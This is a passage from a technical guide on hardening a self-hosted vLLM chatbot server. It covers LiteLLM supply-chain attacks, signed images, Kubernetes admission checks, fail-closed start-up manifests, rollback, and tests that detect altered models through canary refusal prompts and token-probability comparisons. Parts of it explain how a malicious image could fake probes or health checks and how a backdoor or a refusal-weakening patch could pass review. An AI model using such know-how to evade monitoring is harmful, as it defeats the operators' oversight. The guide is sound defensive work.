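Many publishers do not sign their models. In that case, the company compares its download with the publisher's hashes and signs its own copy, which lets it detect any later change.

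The table compares the controls for a deployer who was installing a new LiteLLM version on the day of each attack.

| Control | What a pass proves | PyPI packages, 24 March | Docker image, 21 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest or lock file from an earlier day | The content is the same as on that day | Blocks the new versions | Blocks the new image |
| Digest or lock file made that day | The content has not changed since then | Passes | Passes |
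| Cosign signature | The expected key or identity signed this image | Does not apply, as these were not images | Passes |
| Provenance, with an exact check of the source | The record names the expected source | Would probably block them, because the attackers bypassed the pipeline | Would probably block it, because the records named the wrong repository |
| Model signature | The model files match the signed list | Passes | Passes |

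The March entry for provenance assumes that the deployer required provenance for Python packages and refused those without it.

### Rejecting images in the cluster

These checks protect the company only if every new server has to pass them. Suppose the company runs its server on Kubernetes, which starts containers in units called Pods. When someone asks Kubernetes to create a Pod, its API server first checks that person's permissions. It can then send the request to an admission webhook, a separate program that accepts or rejects the request. The company's webhook is a signature verifier. It decides by fetching the image's signatures from the registry and checking them against the company's public keys.

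The company also requires every request to name its image by digest. If a request used a tag, someone could move the tag after the verifier checked the image, and the machine could then download a different one. Some verifiers avoid this by replacing the tag with the digest they checked.

If Kubernetes can't reach the verifier, the `failurePolicy` setting determines whether it creates the Pod. In the current stable version of the webhook interface, the default is `Fail`, so Kubernetes waits for an answer, for 10 seconds by default, and then refuses to create the Pod. The earlier beta version, which Kubernetes removed in version 1.22, defaulted to `Ignore` and admitted the Pod unchecked. Old instructions may still describe that behaviour, and a verifier's installation file can set either value. The company therefore reads the setting from its own cluster, then turns the verifier off in a test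 cluster and tries to create a Pod.

The verifier may also be running but unable to reach the registry. If it still returns an answer, Kubernetes follows that answer rather than `failurePolicy`. The company tests this case separately by blocking the verifier's network connection.

Because the check fails closed, Kubernetes can't replace the company's server if its machine breaks down while the verifier is offline. Servers that are already running aren't affected, because Kubernetes checks only new requests. The company runs two copies of the verifier on different machines to make an outage less likely. It also exempts the verifier's own Pods from the rule, since otherwise the verifier might be unable to restart after a complete outage. Anyone who can create Pods in the exempt part of the cluster can avoid the check, so the company restricts that permission to two administrators.

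People can get around the rule in other ways. Kubernetes lets an administrator attach a temporary debugging container to a running Pod. With enough privileges, a program in that container may be able to alter the engine's memory, so the company's rule has to cover these containers explicitly. Someone who controls the host can start a container without going through the API server, which no admission rule can prevent. A cluster administrator can also delete the rule, so the company records every change to it in a separate system.

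An approved image can still start with the wrong settings. The request to create a Pod contains the launch command, the environment variables and the list of mounts, so the company compares these with the values in its inventory. Kubernetes can make simple comparisons without a webhook, so these checks keep working when the verifier is offline. The company requires the values of environment variables to appear in the request itself, because Kubernetes can also read them from a separate object called a ConfigMap, which someone could change after the Pod had passed the check. The new values would take effect the next time the container restarted.

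### How long to wait before a new release

A simple defence against a malicious release is to wait before installing it. PyPI offered the October package for an hour and 44 minutes. In its notice about the March attack, LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but it also warns anyone who installed LiteLLM within a window of more than five hours. Even if the longer figure is right, a deployer who waited one day would have avoided both attacks.

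Waiting works only if someone else finds the problem first. If everyone waited a week, fewer users would notice a fault like the one that exposed the March malware. But automated scanners don't depend on users noticing a fault. TecnoAndroid reports that several security companies detected the October attack within six minutes of publication.

An engine altered to give wrong answers could go unnoticed for much longer than those six minutes, because scanners have less to detect in it than in malware that steals passwords. Even the backdoor in the compression library XZ Utils, which was meant to give an attacker access to servers, went unnoticed for about five weeks in 2024. So a waiting period cannot replace the company's own review.

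Waiting also helps deployers avoid ordinary mistakes. In July 2026 a genuine LiteLLM release changed where it placed system messages in some requests, which stopped a cache from working. LiteLLM reports that replies were still correct but that affected customers' teams spent two to three times as much per day for the same usage. It released a fix after six days.

Waiting also delays security fixes. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had confirmed that a later release was safe. It later disclosed a flaw in the code that checks API keys, which affected every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. Users who stayed on 1.82.6 avoided the malware but still had the flaw until they upgraded.

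Attackers may also use a published fix to work out how to exploit the flaw. LiteLLM argues that AI agents have made this faster, and in November it opened a private registry through which it distributes fixes for the most severe flaws before making those fixes public. A deployer without access to such a registry learns of a fix at the same time as attackers do, so waiting to apply it gives them more time to exploit the flaw.

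### The company's decision

The company waits seven days before admitting an ordinary release. When vLLM's releases are two weeks apart, the company will be one release behind about half the time. It accepts this delay for new features and speed improvements, but it treats security fixes differently.

| Situation | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Ordinary release | Waits seven days, then reviews and tests it |
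| Fix for a flaw that nobody can exploit on the company's server | Waits seven days |
| Fix for a flaw that a customer's request could exploit | Copies the fix to the current version, reviews it as one of the company's own patches, and deploys it the same day if it passes |
| The same kind of flaw, but the fix is too large to copy | Restricts access to the affected feature, waits one day, and compares every file before deployment |
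| A supplier withdraws a release | Blocks its digest and replaces any server that runs it |

For example, a flaw in how vLLM processes images would not affect the text-only shop assistant, as long as the company has turned image input off. A flaw that let anyone run code by sending a long message would affect it, and the company would not wait a week to fix that.

The company now also has two reviewers sign each image's digest after they finish the audit. If the build pipeline signed images automatically, an intruder who took it over would get a valid signature, as happened at LiteLLM. The cluster accepts an image only if both reviewers have signed it. Each reviewer's private key is stored on a small hardware device that must be touched to sign, so an intruder who stole their GitHub tokens could not produce the signatures. The rule has no temporary exception for busy weeks; if a reviewer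 is away, a third person signs with their own device.

The image under review is based on a vLLM release that is more than seven days old, and its provenance lists the expected source and workflow. It adds one plugin, which replaces one function, and the rebuilt version no longer contains the .pth file from Coverage.py. The package hashes match the lock file, and the model file hashes match the publisher's list. Both reviewers sign the digest, and the company admits the image. The company also keeps the previous approved image in its registry so that it can roll back if the new one causes trouble.

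## Making the server refuse to start when a check fails

The company's cluster has admitted the image, but the hardware fix inside it still has to take effect every time the server starts. The company would rather have no server for an hour than one that gives customers wrong answers, so it wants start-up to fail closed, meaning the server won't start if the fix hasn't taken effect. Most patching code fails open by default, which lets the server start anyway.

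### How ordinary patching fails open

The sample code that Bhatt published on vLLM's blog includes a version guard, which compares the installed version of vLLM with the oldest version the patch supports. If vLLM is too old, the guard logs a warning and skips the patch, and start-up continues. Because skipping a patch raises no error, the code adds it to a list of successes and then logs its name after "Successfully applied", even though the patch never ran.

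The guard sets no upper limit on the vLLM version, so a patch also runs on releases that came out after it was written. If a new release renames the function that a patch replaces, the sample code creates a new function under the old name, and nothing in vLLM calls it. The code still logs the function as "replaced", because it creates the name before checking whether the name exists.

The sample code also silently skips any function whose name starts with an underscore, the usual Python convention for internal functions. FlashHead's main patch replaces a function called `_get_logits`. If its developers had used Bhatt's framework, the log would have reported success, but the engine would have kept its original scoring.

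The Hugging Face article on FlashHead advises plugin authors to catch the error and continue if vLLM no longer contains the code they want to patch. This makes sense for an optional patch such as FlashHead's change to EAGLE, a method of drafting several tokens ahead, because a version of vLLM without EAGLE doesn't need the change. If the company's hardware fix handled errors the same way, a failed patch would leave the faulty function in use.

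FlashHead's special architecture names guard against only part of this problem, because they show that the plugin is installed but not that any of its six patches took effect.

### What vLLM does when a plugin fails

vLLM loads a general plugin in two stages, and treats errors in each differently. It first imports the plugin's code. If the import fails, vLLM logs the error and goes on without the plugin. Once it has imported all the plugins it can, it calls the function that each one supplies. No code in the loader catches errors from these calls, so an error there stops the process from starting unless the program that called the loader catches it.

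Bhatt's sample fails closed in one case, apparently by accident. Its plugin function imports vLLM's scheduler class outside its error handling. If a new release has moved that class, the server will not start, even if the operator has switched the patch off.

An error in one worker process is enough to stop the whole server. Each worker calls the plugin loader while it starts, and vLLM's worker code does not catch errors from that call either. In vLLM 0.12.0, the parent process waits for a "ready" message from every worker. If one worker fails before sending it, the parent raises an error and signals the others to stop, then kills any still running after four seconds. In the log from a user's forum post, *NCCL error across 2 machines 2x4GPUs need advice*, such a failure ends with the API server exiting because the engine core did not start.

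vLLM marks its plugins as loaded before it runs them. If a program catches an error from the loader and calls it again, the second call returns at once and applies nothing. This mainly concerns programs that call the loader themselves, as the offline example in Snowflake's *Arctic Inference Documentation* does for a plugin that speeds up vLLM. FlashHead has the same weakness, because it also marks its patches as applied before applying them.

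| What goes wrong | Response | Does the server start unpatched? |
|---|---|---|
| The plugin is not installed | No message at the ordinary log level | Yes |
| `VLLM_PLUGINS` contains a misspelt name | No message at the ordinary log level | Yes |
| Python cannot import the plugin | vLLM logs an error | Yes |
| The plugin's function raises an error | vLLM does not catch it | No |
| The plugin catches its own error | Depends on the plugin; Bhatt's sample logs it | Yes |
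| Two plugins have the same name | vLLM runs only the last one it finds | Yes, if the last one is not the patch |

The first two rows follow from the purpose of the `VLLM_PLUGINS` allowlist, which permits plugins to load but does not require them to. Naming the hardware fix there does not make it a requirement for the server to start.

Apache Traffic Server, a web proxy, stops if any plugin listed in its global configuration fails to load. Its documentation argues that nobody can know in general whether the service is safe without a given plugin, because a plugin can affect who can access what. The same argument applies to a patch that can change any reply.

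SGLang stops for some failed patches but not others. It records which package registered each patch, and stops if a patch from the selected hardware platform's package fails. It treats plugins from other packages as optional, so that a broken one cannot take the server down. If the company ran SGLang and installed its fix as a separate package, SGLang would treat the fix as optional. Only the operator knows which patches a server needs, so the company has to write them down.

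### The manifest

A manifest is a signed list of hashes and settings that describes the known-good build, which is the combination of image, patches, settings and weights that the reviewers approved.

| Entry | What it records for the company's server | Where the check runs |
|---|---|---|
| Image | The digest that both reviewers signed | Outside the image |
| Launch settings | The command, environment variables and mounts | Outside the image |
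| Host | The GPU type and driver version | Outside the image |
| Model directory | A hash of every file, including the weights and the chat template | Outside the image |
| Plugins and start-up files | One plugin, with its package version and entry point, and no `.pth` or `.start` files beyond the approved list | Inside the image |
| Patched function | A hash of the original function and one of its replacement | Inside, in both workers |
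| Numerical probe | Fixed inputs, expected results and the largest permitted error | Inside, in both workers |

The manifest can't be part of the image because it contains the image's digest, which would change if the manifest were added. The company stores the manifest separately and mounts it read-only.

Each manifest also has a release number, and the company keeps a list of the numbers it currently accepts, usually the latest and the one before. Otherwise, an intruder could pair an old image that has a known flaw with its old manifest, and every signature and hash would match.

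### The start-up sequence

Two small programs, a checker and a launcher, carry out the checks. The checker runs first, from a separate image that contains nothing else. In Kubernetes, it can run as an init container, which must finish successfully before the main container starts. The launcher is part of the serving image and starts vLLM. The company's reviewers read both programs.

1. The checker verifies the reviewers' signatures on the manifest and looks up its release number. It carries the public keys in its own image, so nobody can replace them by editing the serving image.
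2. The checker compares the image digest, launch command, variables and mounts with the manifest. The admission rule has already compared most of these, but a second comparison costs little and still works if an administrator has weakened the rule. The checker then compares the driver version and hashes every file in the model directory. If it can read 2 GB a second, the company's 16 GB of weights take about 8 seconds.
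3. The launcher lists the plugins and Python start-up files and stops if it finds any that the manifest lacks, or two plugins with the same name.
4. In each process that loads the plugin, the plugin hashes the function it is about to replace and compares the result with the manifest.
5. The plugin replaces the function. It does not catch errors, and it marks the patch as applied only after the replacement succeeds.
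6. When the engine has finished loading, the launcher asks every worker which version of the function it is using.
7. Every worker runs the numerical probe and returns the result.
8. The launcher opens the server to requests.

Step 4 replaces the usual version guard with a hash check, because a version number can stay the same after someone has copied new files over the engine, and can change when the patched function has not. The hash check confirms that the function is the one the patch's author saw. It will also stop the server when vLLM fixes the fault itself, so the company learns that it may be able to delete the patch.

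The function's hash does not cover the other functions it calls. The image digest covers the files containing those functions, as long as nothing overwrites the files at boot. To prevent overwriting, the company starts the container with a read-only file system and gives vLLM separate writable directories for its caches.

Hashing the model files leaves a smaller gap. The engine reads the files again after the checker has finished, so someone with write access on the host could change one in between. The company keeps the model on a disk that only two host administrators can write to, but a malicious administrator could still change a file.

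The check in step 6 has to wait until the engine has loaded, because vLLM can still change code after the plugins have run. In each worker, vLLM then lets the hardware platform replace some of the engine's GPU kernels, so a check inside the plugin would finish too early to detect the replacement.

### When one of two workers lacks the patch

A patch that misses a process can still look successful in the log. Gornshtein's *vLLM on GB10* describes how this happened at MegaCpp, a project that needed vLLM to load a text-only version of Qwen3.5. The team patched vLLM's list of models in the parent process. The first logs showed the right model class, but the worker processes did not have the patch.

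The cause was how the workers started. With a method called spawn, each worker starts as a new Python process and imports its code from disk, so it does not receive changes made in the parent's memory. With fork, each worker starts as a copy of the parent, including those changes. According to vLLM's *Python Multiprocessing*, which describes an older version, the `vllm` command uses spawn, while other programs that run vLLM use fork by default. A monkey patch could therefore work in an engineer's test script but fail on the production server.

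Gornshtein's team instead changed the engine's files on disk, so that every worker would import the same code. The team preferred this to a plugin because they found the result easier to audit. When they build the image, they also check that Python can import the new class. That check would catch a missing file, but it runs before any worker exists, so it can't confirm what the workers do at boot.

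The company uses a plugin, which vLLM loads in every worker, but a plugin can also fail in just one of them. Suppose the hardware fix reads a small file of tuning values when Python imports the fix. Both workers start together, and worker 0 rewrites the file while worker 1 is reading it, so the import fails in worker 1. vLLM logs the error, worker 1 continues with the original function and loads its half of the model, and both workers report that they are ready.

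Without further checks, the server would now accept requests. The patched function works on each GPU's share of a layer, and the workers then add their results together. Suppose the correct results for one number in the hidden state are 0.80 and −0.30, but the faulty function in worker 1 returns −0.10:

correct: 0.80 + (−0.30) = 0.50

actual: 0.80 + (−0.10) = 0.70

Both workers receive the sum, so both continue with 0.70. Comparing their hidden states would show no difference, although both are wrong.

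vLLM's ordinary health check would not find the problem either. In version 0.12.0 the parent asks every worker to run a health function and waits up to ten seconds for the answers. The basic version of that function returns without testing anything, so a healthy result means only that the workers are responding.

The launcher therefore checks each worker directly. vLLM lets an operator add functions to its workers through a worker extension, a class named in the launch settings. The parent can call one of these functions in all the workers at once and collect a reply from each. The call has to request every reply, because if it requests only worker 0's, version 0.12.0 logs an error that occurs in worker 1 but does not return it to the caller.

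The company puts its check in an extension rather than in the plugin, because a worker that failed to import the plugin would lack the check too. vLLM also carries on if it cannot import a plugin, but if it cannot import the extension, the worker fails and the server stops.

In this case the launcher requires both workers to return the hash of the replacement function. Worker 0 does, but worker 1 returns the hash of the original function, so the launcher shuts the engine down before any customer can connect.

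An extension covers only the workers, which is enough for a patch to the forward pass. If the company patched the scheduler, it would have to run the same check in the engine core.

### The numerical probe

The matching hashes in step 6 show that a worker holds the right code. The probe shows that the code gives the right answer on that GPU. Each worker runs the function on a fixed list of numbers and compares its results yᵢ with reference values rᵢ, which the company calculated earlier at high precision on an ordinary processor:

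e = max |yᵢ − rᵢ| / max |rᵢ|

Here e is the largest error divided by the largest reference value. It will rarely be zero, because storing a number in bf16 can change it by up to about 0.4% and the function adds its own rounding errors. The company runs the probe many times on good and faulty set-ups before choosing a limit. If the patched function's error never exceeds 0.6% and the original's is at least 20% on the affected GPUs, a limit of 2% separates them clearly.

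The choice of inputs matters more than the exact limit. Some faults appear only with certain amounts of data, like the one in Anthropic's token selection that depended on how many requests ran together. The company uses the inputs on which its engineers first reproduced the fault, and adds single-token inputs and long prompts.

Calling the function directly can also miss a problem in compiled code. During real requests, vLLM may run a compiled version of the forward pass, and a kernel left over from an unpatched server could still contain the faulty function. The launcher therefore also runs one short fixed prompt through the whole model and compares the scores with recorded ones. This comparison needs the same care over rounding. One prompt is too little to test how the model behaves, so the larger set of canary prompts is used for that.

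### Checks from outside the image

All the steps that run inside the image depend on software from the image being checked, including the launcher, the hash function and Python itself. If someone has replaced the image with a malicious one, its launcher can skip the tests and report that they passed.

The checks that run from a separate image do not rely on anything the serving image reports. They can confirm that Kubernetes is about to start the approved digest with the approved settings and model files. If so, the launcher inside the serving image is the one the reviewers read, so its check results are worth considering. If the outside checks fail, the company ignores anything the serving image reports.

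Something outside the image should also control when customers can reach the server. Kubernetes sends requests only to containers that pass a readiness probe, but the container usually answers the probe itself, so a malicious image could pass it immediately. The company's load balancer, which forwards the shop's requests to the server, adds a server only after the checker has recorded a pass for that particular container.

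Testing the patched function from outside is harder. A malicious image could store the expected results of a fixed probe and return them without running the function. An outside program can prevent this by sending random inputs and calculating the answers itself. But the image could still answer probes with a correct copy of the function and use a different one for customers. To rule that out, an investigator would have to read the workers' memory from the host while they handled real requests.

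The outside checks detect a substituted image, a changed variable or an altered chat template, while the inside checks detect accidental failures, such as the import error in worker 1, that leave every approved file and setting unchanged. Both sets of checks depend on the host, so an intruder who controls it could falsify the checker's results.

Even checks that nobody can fake enforce only the state their author chose. A public project from 2026 has a start-up patch that makes the model refuse fewer requests, and calls the patch "fail-closed" because the server will not run without it. The term describes how reliably a server keeps to a chosen state, not whether that state is good. If the company's reviewers had missed a backdoor, the manifest would list its hash, and the server would refuse to start without the backdoor.

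A deployer who receives a "fail-closed" image from someone else should ask what it requires to start and who reviewed those requirements. The company writes its own manifest for any image it did not build.

### Restart loops

The drawback of refusing to start is that any mistake in the manifest or the checks can take the shop's assistant offline. An employee who accidentally changes one character of the chat template will take it offline at the next restart, as will an attacker who has access to that file and only wants to cause an outage.

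Kubernetes normally restarts a container that exits with an error. By default it waits 10 seconds before the first restart and doubles the wait after each further failure, up to five minutes. Restarting suits a temporary fault such as the one in worker 1, which would probably disappear on the second attempt. But a wrong hash will fail the check every time, so the container will keep restarting until someone intervenes.

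Running the checker before the model loads limits the time wasted on failed starts. Suppose the engine needs four minutes to load the model and compile its kernels. The checker finds a wrong chat template in seconds, but the launcher finds a missing patch only after those four minutes. Three failed starts caused by a missing patch take about twelve and a half minutes, including the waits between them.

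The company allows three start attempts when a worker or the probe fails. After the third, the launcher stays running without accepting requests so an engineer can examine the processes. A failed signature or hash alerts an engineer after the first attempt, since retrying will not help. The company also investigates failures that disappear on a second attempt, because a restart would hide a fault like the badly written tuning file in the hardware fix, which could then return on a busy day.

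When checks run only at boot, a problem can also go unnoticed until the next restart. If a host administrator updates the GPU driver, the server may keep running, and nobody notices that the driver version no longer matches the manifest. The server then refuses to start after a power cut at night. To find such mismatches sooner, the company runs the outside checks once a day against the running server and reports any failure without shutting it down.

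Refusing to start is worthwhile if wrong answers would do more harm than no answers. Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 requests a day. An outage of twelve and a half minutes affects about 87 of them, and those customers can read the returns policy on the shop's website. If the faulty function spoils 5% of replies and goes unnoticed for a week, 3,500 customers get a bad answer, and most have no reason to doubt it. The company therefore requires the hardware fix. It would let the server start without a plugin that only records statistics, for the reason SGLang gives.

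### Emergency overrides

Eventually a check will fail for a harmless reason while customers are waiting, and someone will want to switch it off. The simplest override is an environment variable that makes the launcher skip its checks. But anyone who can edit the launch command could set it, including the employee the checks were partly meant to stop. Engineers may also forget to remove the variable, and the server would then keep starting without any checks.

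The company uses a signed exception instead. It lists the build, the single check to skip, the reason and the expiry time. Two reviewers sign it with the same hardware devices they use to sign images, and the checker verifies their signatures before the server starts. A separate system keeps a copy, so investigators can later find out which servers ran without which checks.

For example, the reviewers might accept a new driver version for four hours after an urgent security update on the host. The launcher would still run the numerical probe to check whether the hardware fix works with the new driver. After four hours, the launcher would shut the server down unless the reviewers had approved a new manifest. If the launcher checked the expiry time only during start-up, a server that never restarted could keep running under the exception for months.

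The reviewers cannot waive the checks on the manifest signature and the image digest, because without them nobody would know which code was running the remaining checks. They also don't waive the worker check for the hardware fix.

### Rolling back to the last known-good build

The company can often restore service faster by returning to the previous build than by repairing the new one. It has to restore the whole build, including the settings, chat template, model files, manifest and separate volume of compiled kernels. If an engineer restored only the old image, it might start with a variable the new release introduced or a template written for a newer version. The checker would then refuse the image.

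Rolling back to an earlier build can get a server working again, but it can also bring back an old security flaw. When the company blocks a digest because of a flaw, it also removes that build's release number from the list the checker accepts. If an engineer tries to return to that build during an outage, the server will not start. This is inconvenient, but someone working quickly at night is unlikely to remember every flaw the company has fixed since.

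Outages are easiest to avoid during upgrades. Kubernetes can keep the old server running until its replacement is ready, but the replacement needs its own GPUs, and the company's only two are in use. The company therefore rents a second machine with two GPUs of the same type for a few hours during each upgrade. The new build runs the whole start-up sequence there while the old one serves customers. If a check fails, the company abandons the upgrade without interrupting service.

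When a new version fails to become ready, Kubernetes reports that the update has stalled, by default after ten minutes, and leaves the operator to decide whether to return to the old version. The company has automated that rollback only for builds that were already serving customers. If such a build fails three times after a restart, the cluster starts the previous build, which must pass every check against its own manifest.

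If the previous build also fails, both failures probably have the same cause. An engineer checks the host first, comparing its driver, GPUs and mounted files with those from the last successful start. Until the comparison is done, the server stays offline and the shop's website links customers to the returns policy.

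## Testing behaviour before and after traffic is admitted

The company's start-up checks run only one short prompt through the whole model, and a backdoor that the reviewers missed would pass every check. The company therefore also tests the model's replies, once before admitting customers and then daily.

| Kind of test | What it needs | What it detects best |
|---|---|---|
| Canary prompts | Prompts with known results, and a way to score replies | Weaker refusals, lost knowledge, wrong answers about the shop |
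| Comparison of token probabilities | A known-good build, and the server's scores or chosen tokens | Small changes to the prompt, forward pass or sampler |
| Statistical test on sampled text | Many replies from the server and from a known-good build | Changes in wording that nobody thought to score |

All three compare the server with a known-good build. Two healthy servers can reply differently to the same prompt, so the company first has to know how much they normally differ.

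### Why identical requests get different replies

Replies to the same request can differ even at temperature zero, when the sampler makes no random choices. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes sending a Qwen3 model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting. The model produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

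The differences come from rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding the first sum loses the 0.1. If it cancels the two large numbers first, it gets 0.1. Thinking Machines found that the common explanation for why the order varies, that a GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order, is incomplete. A GPU that repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result every time, and a normal forward pass contains no step where the order in which cores finish affects the result.

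The batch (the group of requests that the engine processes together) does vary. To stay fast, GPU kernels split their sums differently for small and large batches, so a customer's reply can depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

The remedy is to use kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With such kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical, but generation was slower. An 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU took 26 seconds to write 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens with standard vLLM, 55 seconds in deterministic mode, and 42 seconds in that mode with an improved attention kernel. In September 2025, the deterministic mode was a demonstration built on vLLM, and some of the attention changes were not yet public. An operator who wants a deterministic mode today should check which models, GPUs and features their version of the engine supports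 in that mode.

The demonstration replaced PyTorch operations while the engine ran, so it was a runtime patch too. On the company's server, a mode that works this way might replace the function that the hardware fix corrects. If the company turned it on only for tests, the tests would also run different kernels from the ones that serve customers.

The company leaves deterministic mode off and controls the batch instead. Before it admits customers, it sends the test prompts one at a time, in the same order, to the new server and to a known-good server with the same type of GPU. Both servers then process the same batches, so their scores should match exactly. The post does not cover sums computed across several GPUs, so the company first runs the known-good build twice to check that its own scores match. Some faults appear only on a busy server, so the company then repeats the tests under simulated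 load and allows for rounding differences in those results.

### Canary prompts and the alarm threshold

A hundred of the company's canary prompts ask for things the model should refuse. The rest test its abilities with questions about the shop's rules and general facts. The company needs both groups because a steering patch can weaken refusals while barely changing the model's score on knowledge questions.

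Refusals are harder to score than questions with one right answer, because a program that looks for "I can't" would record a refusal even if the model went on to give the forbidden instructions. The company has a second model judge whether each reply supplies what the prompt asked for, and people check a sample of its judgements. The company doesn't update the judge between tests, since a new judge could change the refusal count even if the server had not changed.

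Even a good model sometimes complies when it should refuse. Suppose the known-good build complies with 5% of disallowed prompts. A test with 100 prompts should then produce about five compliant replies, but chance will sometimes produce eight or nine. If the model complies with each prompt independently with probability p, the chance of 12 or more compliant replies is

P(X ≥ 12) = Σ C(100, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 12 to 100

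where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts from 100.

| True compliance rate | Chance of an alarm at 12 or more |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4% |
| 8% | 10% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 98.7% |

With a daily test, an alarm set at 12 would go off by mistake about once every eight months. It would nearly always catch a rise to 20% but would usually miss a rise to 10%. With 400 prompts and an alarm set at 33, the false-alarm rate stays near 0.4%, and the chance of catching a rise to 10% increases to about 90%.

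The row for 8% shows why the baseline has to be accurate. If the company had estimated its 5% baseline from only 100 prompts, the true rate could easily be 8%, and a healthy server would set off the alarm one day in ten. The company therefore measures the baseline on 2,000 prompts.

The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent. If the set is 20 requests in five wordings each, and the model treats all five alike, the count moves in steps of five. An alarm at 12 then requires the model to comply with at least three of the 20 requests. The false-alarm rate rises to about 7.5%, and the chance of catching a rise to 20% falls to about 79%.

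Fixed prompts at temperature zero also fit the assumption poorly, because the known-good build will comply with nearly the same five prompts every time and the count hardly varies between runs. The 0.4% figure applies to a company that draws 100 new prompts at random from a large pool for each test.

When the prompt set is fixed, comparing results prompt by prompt is better than comparing totals. If a patch made the model refuse the five prompts it originally complied with and comply with five others, the total would stay at five but ten results would change. If two runs differ only because of rounding noise, changes towards compliance and away from it should be equally likely. In that case, if eight results change, the chance that all eight change towards compliance is 1 in 256.

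When the count sets off the alarm, the company repeats the test with 100 new prompts from the pool. Two false alarms in a row would happen about once in 55,000 tests, while a rise to 20% would set off both alarms about 97% of the time. After a second alarm, the company takes the server offline and returns to the previous build.

### Testing samples of text

Canary scores reveal only changes in what the company chose to score. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a more general method that compares two samples of replies. The tester sends the same prompts many times to a server and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether both sets of replies could have come from the same source.

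Their best version of the test takes two replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. It then calculates

d = w₁ + w₂ − 2b

where w₁ and w₂ are the average counts for pairs from the same source and b is the average for pairs from different sources. Suppose two replies from the same source match at 20 of 50 positions on average, and two from different sources match at 17. Then d = 20 + 20 − 34 = 6. To find out whether 6 is unusual, the tester shuffles the replies into two random groups, recalculates d and repeats this 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the test reports a difference.

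Gao and colleagues tried this with 25 prompts that asked models to continue text from Wikipedia. With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a model that had been quantised or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern in its choice of words). It always detected the substitution of an unrelated model, but detected some substitutions within the Llama family only about three-quarters of the time. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. They also tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 produced different text from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

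This test needs no access to scores, and it covers everything that affects the reply, including the sampler and any output filter. But it can't show whether a difference matters, and a pass applies only to the prompts tested. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to unofficial resellers of commercial models, using harmful requests as well as mathematics and science questions. It warns that a pass does not certify a service as faithful to the official model. The company therefore runs the test on both its disallowed prompts and ordinary customer questions.

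### Comparing token probabilities

A test that uses token probabilities needs far fewer replies than one that uses only sampled words, because a sampled word shows which token was chosen but not how probable it was. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the one-letter prompt "x" and requested one token in return, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They collected ten such results from each of two servers, averaged each token's log probability, and randomly shuffled the results to judge the difference between the servers.

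They compared this with a test on sampled text and with 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, which work like the company's canary prompts for ability. The benchmark contained 290 altered versions of five open-weight models, some with very small changes. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a test scores an altered model higher than an unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

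| Test | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |
| First-token probabilities | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |

The intervals for the algebra questions and the first-token test overlap, so the two differ most clearly in cost. Model Equality Testing did worse here than in its original experiments, probably because many of the changes were much smaller.

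Chauvin and colleagues also ran the first-token test every hour for more than four months on 189 commercial services. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They name four providers they contacted, none of which confirmed a change or gave any details, so nobody outside the providers knows how many of the suspected changes were real.

A one-letter prompt can miss a patch that acts only on long conversations or on questions about returns. Fine-tuning or deleting weights usually changes almost every output, including the first token after "x", but such a patch can leave that token unchanged. The company therefore compares scores throughout its canary prompts and replies.

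It also picks some prompts for their sensitivity. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) showed that the best prompts at low temperatures are those for which the two most likely tokens are almost equally likely, because a tiny change to the model can reverse their order. If one token is far more likely than the others, the output stays the same after such a change. The paper found sensitive prompts by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those whose output token varied, which took fewer than 1,500 requests on most services tested.

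The company can find prompts where the top tokens are nearly tied by reading the known-good build's scores. The outputs for these prompts are also the most likely to change with the batch size, so the company sends each prompt many times and compares how often each token appears.

### Checking whole replies

The tests so far need special requests. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a method that can check ordinary replies after the server has sent them. A trusted engine reads the prompt and the finished reply in a single pass, which in practice processes tokens three to five times as fast as generating them. For each position, the method, called Token-DiFR, compares the token the server chose with the one the trusted engine would have chosen:

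δ = maxᵢ(zᵢ + T gᵢ) − (zₖ + T gₖ)

Here z is the trusted engine's list of scores, k is the server's token, T is the temperature, and g is the list of random numbers used in sampling. Two engines that start from the same seed, a number that determines the random draws, get the same g. If they choose the same token, the margin δ is zero. More than 98% of tokens matched when the server was working properly.

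Suppose the trusted engine answers the laptop question with "30" 99% of the time and "14" 1% of the time, as in the earlier example. The gap between their scores is ln(99), or about 4.6, and this would be the token's margin if the server answered "14" at temperature zero.

The researchers tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 after about 300 tokens. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect lower precision in the stored results for earlier tokens. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, using a different type of GPU or a different engine as the reference hardly reduced accuracy. Results for the largest model were noisier. When the researchers allowed for differences between GPUs, even 10,000 tokens were not enough to reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

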